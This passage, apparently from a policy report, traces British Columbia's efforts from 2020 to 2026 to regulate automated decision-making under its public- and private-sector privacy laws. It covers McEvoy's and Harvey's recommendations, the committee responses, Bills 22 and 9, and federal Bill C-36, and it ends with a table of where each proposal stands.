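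The software's conclusion that she lives with her former partner may be harder to correct than the address. The Government of British Columbia's *Guide to Good Privacy Practices* gives the example of Mary, who can have a wrong date of birth corrected when a benefit depends on her age. But the guide says people can correct only factual information, not evaluations. The ministry might treat a statement that the woman lives with her former partner as a fact, but an 80% likelihood score as an evaluation.

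If her file contained several old addresses and a gap in her employment history, she would also have to guess from the limited disclosure which of them had caused the refusal. The official who heard her objection might not know either, if the vendor had kept its secrets from the ministry too.

The traceable record could help with this. Under McEvoy's wording of Recommendation 11, secrecy limits what the ministry must explain to the applicant but does not excuse it from keeping the record. The ministry would have to obtain a log from the vendor, which the reviewing official could presumably consult. But the recommendation does not specify who may read the record or who decides whether a vendor's claim of secrecy is justified.

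To get around the secrecy, the three offices had suggested that vendors in high-risk cases open their systems to a closed review by a body such as the Ombudsperson or the privacy commissioner, which would be legally bound in how it handled what it saw. McEvoy did not include this in Recommendation 11. A ministry can also solve much of the problem before it signs a contract by refusing to buy software whose decisions it is not allowed to explain. It is less free to refuse classified systems, where the government itself usually imposes the secrecy.

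### Individual rights or advance scrutiny

The OIPC told the committee about two other sets of proposals for public-sector law. One, from the federal privacy commissioner's office, focused on the individual. For automated decisions, the office wanted a definition, a right to a meaningful explanation and to human intervention, a specific standard for explanations, and a duty to log and trace the personal information used. McEvoy's fallback for trade secrets and classified information follows the federal proposal almost word for word.

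A committee that reviewed Newfoundland and Labrador's access and privacy law had put more weight on oversight. It also wanted a definition, and records of how systems make decisions. The committee proposed that a public body planning an automated system would have to notify the province's commissioner while developing the program, complete an algorithmic impact assessment (a study of the system's likely effects), and give the assessment to the commissioner on request. The commissioner would also gain an explicit power to monitor automated systems and comment on them. British Columbia's commissioner already had part of that power under section 42(1)(g).

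McEvoy described these assessments and notices to the committee but did not call for either in Recommendations 10 and 11. He did not explain the omission, which is surprising because he had called for mandatory assessments in the joint report less than a year earlier. The omission matters because rights of explanation and objection work only if individuals use them. If the benefit software wrongly treated a thousand former couples as couples, perhaps thirty people would object and have their refusals reversed. The other refusals would stand unless someone examined the system as a whole. A good assessment might reveal the error before the ministry refused anyone.

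In the federal government's version of this assessment, as the three offices described it in 2021, an institution answers a questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels. A level 1 system needs no notice, peer review or direct human involvement, while a level 4 system needs reviews by two independent experts, a public notice in plain language and a way for a human to intervene. The weakness is that institutions largely assess themselves and may rely on the vendor's account of the risks. An institution that underestimates the risks will also apply weaker safeguards. Chalke found that a later version of the federal directive had moved towards the joint report's recommendations, but that oversight and enforcement remained a problem.

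British Columbia already requires privacy impact assessments under FIPPA, and since Bill 22 they have been required for all new initiatives. According to the Government of British Columbia's *Privacy impact assessments*, the assessments make clear what personal information a public body collects, who can access it, and where and how the body stores it. These questions might reveal that a vendor kept applicants' records on an insecure server, but they could easily miss the software's mistake about former couples. The assessment in the joint report would also cover fairness, security threats and how the algorithm works, and a watchdog would have to review it.

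The commissioner does not see most of the existing assessments. A ministry sends its assessment to the minister responsible for FIPPA. The July 2026 text from BC Publications requires the minister to notify the commissioner only if the assessment concerns a common or integrated program (broadly, one that several bodies run together), and then to provide it if the commissioner asks. Other public bodies must submit their assessments directly to the commissioner, but also only for these programs, according to BC Laws, the province's online collection of statutes.

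Bill 22 also removed a duty to send the commissioner assessments of projects that link personal data from different databases. McEvoy's Recommendation 9 called for regulations on the privacy, transparency and oversight of such projects. These regulations might well cover the benefit software, because it matches applications against other government records, but they would not cover a system that relied on a single database.

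## What the committees recommended and what became law

The PIPA committee reported first, in December 2021. It backed McEvoy's request for the power to fine but put off the question of automated decisions. This account of its findings relies on secondary sources, mainly three law firms' summaries for clients, which differ on what the committee said about AI.

### The PIPA committee on AI and fines

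McMillan's *Special Committee Releases Report Suggesting Changes*, the fullest account, reports that the committee saw value in automated systems but worried about discrimination and loss of privacy. The committee thought PIPA should regulate AI but did not recommend specific rules. Instead, it asked the OIPC to study AI's long-term social and economic effects, consult the public and then propose amendments.

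DLA Piper's *Special Committee publishes report on the modernization of BC private-sector privacy law* (2021) emphasizes the need for change more. It reports that the committee wanted PIPA to reflect automated decision-making and recommended public consultation because regulation could have far-reaching consequences. BLG lists automated decision-making among the issues the committee wanted PIPA to "specifically address" and does not mention a study.

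A business might have expected rules on automated decisions in the next bill after reading BLG's summary alone, but McMillan's would have led it to expect a wait for the OIPC. Both accounts can be right if the committee wanted PIPA to cover automated decisions eventually but was not ready to choose the rules. None of the firms reports that the committee endorsed notice, explanation or human review.

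The request for a study was a little odd because the OIPC had already proposed amendments on the subject in September 2020. The committee had some reason for caution, since witnesses had disagreed about how serious a decision should be before the rules applied, and McEvoy's wording did not settle the question. But the request also gave the government a reason to wait.

The firms agree that the committee wanted the commissioner to be able to fine organizations. DLA Piper quotes the committee's standard that fines be "a sufficient deterrent", and BLG adds that they should be proportionate to the violation. Only McMillan reports that the members disagreed about how large fines should be. Some wanted to update the existing maximum for inflation, while others wanted to move closer to European levels. Inflation since 2004 would have raised PIPA's maximum court fine of $100,000 to roughly $135,000.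 The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The committee also supported compliance agreements and broader audits. According to McMillan's summary, the commissioner could issue findings and orders "where there are reasonable grounds to do so". That wording may preserve some of the condition that McEvoy had found hard to meet.

Two other recommendations could have affected automated decisions indirectly. BLG reports that one would require organizations to assess the privacy risks of new projects involving high-risk sensitive information. According to McMillan, the other would have PIPA cover data without direct identifiers if someone could still work out whom it described. BC Tech had requested nearly the opposite. Under the committee's proposal, a lender that removed names from its customers' files before using them to build a scoring model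 might still need the customers' consent.

McEvoy welcomed the committee's work on the day it reported. In the OIPC's *Statement from BC Information and Privacy Commissioner regarding Special Committee's recommended changes* (2021), he praised the recommendations on fines, audits, breach notification and consent, but did not mention automated decisions.

The government had issued no formal response when BLG wrote its summary, and the legislature has still not adopted the main changes. A partisan split on the committee does not explain this, because the members agreed across party lines, according to FIPA's *Report Highlights Result of Collaboration*.

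### Bill 22 and *FIPPA for the Future*

The government was quicker to amend the public-sector law. Bill 22, passed in November 2021, changed the rules on keeping personal information in Canada and created new privacy offences, according to BLG's *Special Committee Report Recommends Changes To B.C.'s FIPPA Legislation* (2022). The bill also required public bodies to run privacy management programs and report certain breaches. But it gave people no right to know that a decision about them was automated, so McEvoy was still asking for one in 2022.

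The FIPPA committee, which reported in June 2022, made no substantive recommendations on these amendments. Instead, it asked for another special committee to review them within two years. That review does not seem to have happened. In February 2026, FIPA's *2026 Bill 9 Weakens Access in BC* still described the 2022 committee as the last to have reviewed the Act.

*FIPPA for the Future* went further on automated decisions than the PIPA committee had. BLG reports that the FIPPA committee wanted the government to examine the issues raised by new technologies and develop regulations on transparency, privacy and oversight, including notification and record-keeping for automated decisions.

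These correspond to two parts of McEvoy's Recommendation 11, notice and the traceable record. BLG's summary does not list the other two, reasons on request and human review, though regulations on "transparency" could perhaps have covered reasons. If the regulations went no further than notice and records, the woman whose benefit application the software refused would learn that software had made the decision, and the ministry would have a record of how it was made. She would gain no new right to an explanation or to a review by an official who could change the result.

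Cabinet can make regulations without a vote in the legislature, which can be quicker than passing a bill. But a later cabinet can repeal them just as easily, and they cannot go beyond what the Act authorizes. McEvoy had wanted the Act itself to include at least the definition of automated decision-making.

The committee accepted some of his other requests, including a duty on public bodies to correct personal information when they have reasonable grounds, and a requirement to consult the commissioner on bills that affect privacy.

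### Further appeals, 2023 to 2025

By late 2023 the government had drafted principles for its own staff on the responsible use of AI and was consulting only public service employees about them. On 7 December 2023, McEvoy, Ombudsperson Jay Chalke and Human Rights Commissioner Kasari Govender wrote to the minister of citizens' services, Lisa Beare, asking her to consult the public as well. The OIPC's *BC independent oversight offices urge public consultation, legislative reform* (2023) says they also wanted "clear legislation" to protect people when AI is used.

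The three officers called the draft principles a good first step. They also repeated several recommendations from the 2021 joint report, including notice to individuals and the special impact assessment for AI programs that McEvoy had left out of his requests to the FIPPA committee. Govender also recommended protection against discrimination. The principles might change how ministries behave, but they would not necessarily give an enforceable right to someone who was refused a benefit.

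Harvey had taken over from McEvoy by May 2024, when Alberta was reviewing its private-sector privacy law. In the OIPC's *Public Consultation* (2024), a submission to the Alberta committee, he recommended the same three duties for automated decisions and the same power to fine. He referred the committee to his office's 2020 and 2021 submissions for details. The Alberta submission would have been a natural place to use the study that British Columbia's committee wanted, if the OIPC had completed it.

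McEvoy's Recommendation 4 called for a staff member with authority to review *and* change a decision. In Harvey's version, this became "review or change". On a literal reading, an organization could send objections to someone unable to alter the result. The change may well be accidental, but it would remove the most useful part of the proposal.

Alberta's government has since opened a public consultation on updating its privacy law, according to McLennan Ross' *Alberta's Private-Sector Privacy Law*.

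In June 2025 Harvey asked his own province to do the same. In a press release on the OIPC's *Annual Report and Service Plan 2024/2025* (2025), he called for a PIPA fit for the age of AI. The office had received 456 privacy complaints under the two Acts that year, up from 361. The increase shows growing demand for the office's help, but complaint counts are a poor measure of automated decisions, which often go unnoticed.

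### Bill 9 and a new government

The legislature amended FIPPA in 2026 through Bill 9. The government introduced the bill on 26 February, and it received Royal Assent on 28 May, according to Gowling WLG's *British Columbia modernizes freedom of information and public sector access regime*. Most of the bill concerns requests for government records. For instance, it gives public bodies more grounds to ask the commissioner for permission to disregard a request. It contains nothing on notice, explanation or human review for automated decisions.

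Bill 9, the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Amendment Act, 2026* (2026), may nevertheless increase the need for such rules. It lets the minister designate a public body as a "connected services provider". The provider can run an online platform for other public bodies, help them share personal information and identify programs a person may be eligible for. Public bodies can get the information they need for these services from one another instead of from the person.

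If the platform used the same faulty address record that led the ministry's software to treat a woman as living with her former partner, it might never suggest that she apply for social assistance. She would have no refusal to appeal, and Recommendation 11 might not help her, because it applies to decisions and the platform would only have failed to make a suggestion. The broad federal definition in the joint report, which also covers software that assists a human, would be more useful here than a narrow one.

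Bill 9 provides for some scrutiny in advance, as the minister must tell the commissioner about each designation and give him the privacy impact assessment if he asks for it. In the OIPC's *Statement from BC Information and Privacy Commissioner regarding proposed amendments* (2026), Harvey supported the bill's safeguards and said the government had consulted his office while drafting it. He added that the province still needed broader reform, including of private-sector privacy law and the regulation of AI "across all sectors".

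FIPA was much more critical and accused the government of ignoring the 2022 committee's 34 recommendations. That criticism is fair on automated decisions but slightly too harsh overall, because Bill 9 lets the commissioner share information with his counterparts elsewhere in Canada, as the committee had wanted. FIPA itself supported that change.

The Conservatives, then in opposition, made a similar complaint. They moved to delay Bill 9 by six months, partly so that the government could carry out the committee's recommendations. *Conservatives Move to Hoist Bill 9* (Conservative Caucus of British Columbia, 2026) said the recommendations had "sat on the shelf for four years". The motion failed to stop the bill, but the party could soon act on the recommendations itself, having formed the government after the provincial election of 24 October. Lorne Doerkson became premier on 20 November. *British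 Columbia's premier-designate Lorne Doerkson, cabinet to be sworn in today* (Depner, 2026) called his government the province's first Conservative one in almost a century.

While in opposition, the party now in government called for implementing a report whose recommendations include notice and record-keeping for automated decisions. This is weaker than a promise to legislate on AI, because much of the report concerns access to records and the demand did not extend to PIPA. FIPA's *2026 New Provincial Government* (2026) notes that even the party's opposition to Bill 9 was not a plan to repeal it. By early December the government had been in office for about two weeks.

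Harvey made his case again five days after the election. In his *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit* (2026), he said rebuilding trust could start with modernizing privacy laws. He compared giving consent today to sitting in a jetliner's cockpit with a thick manual and a control stick that may not be connected to anything.

### The third federal bill

The federal government has also had trouble passing a new privacy law. Bill C-11 died before the 2021 federal election. Its 2022 successor, Bill C-27, paired privacy reform with a separate law on high-impact AI systems and died when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*.

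The third attempt, Bill C-36, dates from 15 June 2026. It would replace the privacy part of PIPEDA with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Osler's *Guide to the PPCDA* (2026) describes the new act as substantially similar to the privacy law in C-27, apart from several changes, notably to enforcement. Unlike C-27, the bill does not include a separate AI law. Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the bill was still before Parliament in September.

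In their October article, Harvey and colleagues welcomed the bill's safeguard of "telling people when AI is making decisions about them". The details are less generous than that suggests. According to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law*, organizations would have to do two things:

- publish a general account of their use of automated systems in their privacy policies;
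- give individuals an explanation when a system's prediction, recommendation or decision could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on them.

The first duty is much like the rule McEvoy criticized in C-11. The second has a threshold that C-11's right to an explanation lacked. A refused mortgage would meet it, but a late parcel almost certainly would not. Neither duty would give the applicant access to someone who could change the decision. But the bill, like C-11, would apply even if a loan officer made the final decision.

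The regulator could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is higher, the same limits as in C-11. For certain offences the maximum would be $25 million or 5%, as Gowling WLG reports.

### Who would enforce the federal law

The most disputed part of C-36 would move private-sector enforcement from the federal Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would have its own Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner.

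The argument for the change is that one body could handle a case from start to finish. DLA Piper (2026) explains that C-27 would have divided this work among three bodies, which critics thought would weaken and slow enforcement. The new commission could audit organizations, issue binding orders and impose penalties itself, which answers McEvoy's objection to the tribunal in C-11.

But Parliament could also avoid a tribunal by giving the existing commissioner these powers, much as McEvoy wanted British Columbia to do with the OIPC. Critics of a new body question its independence. *Fix Bill C-36* (2026), a campaign by the digital rights group OpenMedia, argues that cabinet would appoint the commission and that the commission would report to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. The legal blog privacylawyer.ca (2026) likewise expects the new commissioner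 to be "more beholden to the government". David Loukidelis, a former British Columbia commissioner, criticized the move on law professor Michael Geist's podcast, in an episode whose title calls it "Unnecessarily Risky Policy".

Harvey and colleagues call for a discussion of the new commission's "design and independence" without rejecting it outright. They argue that local regulators are better placed to handle problems such as landlords who demand too much information from tenants. Harvey has a stake in this because his office would have much less to oversee if the federal government took over private-sector privacy regulation in British Columbia.

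### What C-36 could mean for PIPA

C-36 would let someone refused a mortgage by a Vancouver bank's software get an explanation under the federal Act, but as long as PIPA keeps its exemption from federal law, someone refused by a Vancouver credit union's software would still be covered only by PIPA, which gives no specific right to an explanation.

If C-36 passes, the federal cabinet will probably have to decide whether PIPA is substantially similar to the new law. That test would be harder for PIPA to meet than the current one, because PIPA has no rules on automated decisions and its regulator cannot issue fines. Cabinet might still be lenient, as it was over breach notification.

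Without the exemption, the credit union would come under federal law, and its customers would gain the right to an explanation. But many other people would gain nothing. PIPEDA generally covers employees and job applicants only in federally regulated industries. If the new law keeps that limit, a job applicant rejected by a British Columbia shop's software would still be covered by PIPA and have no right to know about the software. Much of what charities, trade unions and political parties do outside commercial activity would also stay under PIPA.

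These changes are unlikely to happen soon. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites Geist's estimate that the federal law would not take effect until about 2030. That gives British Columbia time to amend PIPA first, but also makes it easier for the province to wait.

The next six-yearly statutory review of PIPA was due in February 2026 if counted from when the last committee was first appointed, or is due in December 2027 if counted from that committee's report. The legislature does not appear to have appointed a new committee. The next FIPPA review would be due in June 2027, six years after the last appointment.

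### Where each proposal stands

The committee responses in this table follow the law firms' summaries.

| Proposal | Committee's response | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PIPA: notice, reasons on request and human review | Wanted PIPA to deal with automated decisions, but asked for further study | No specific rights |
| PIPA: fines imposed by the commissioner | Supported; members disagreed on the amount | The commissioner cannot fine; a court can, after a prosecution |
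| PIPA: compliance agreements | Supported | Not adopted |
| FIPPA: a definition of automated decision-making | Asked the government to examine the subject; no definition reported | No definition |
| FIPPA: notice of automated decisions | Supported, through regulations | No specific duty |
| FIPPA: a traceable record of each decision | Supported record-keeping, through regulations | Public bodies must keep the personal information they used for at least a year, but not a record of how the system decided |
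| FIPPA: reasons on request and human review | No specific recommendation reported | No specific rights; the general duty of fairness and any appeal under the program still apply |
| FIPPA: a duty to correct information on reasonable grounds | Supported | Not adopted; a public body that refuses a correction must note the request |
| FIPPA: power to share information with other Canadian privacy regulators | Supported | Adopted in Bill 9, May 2026 |
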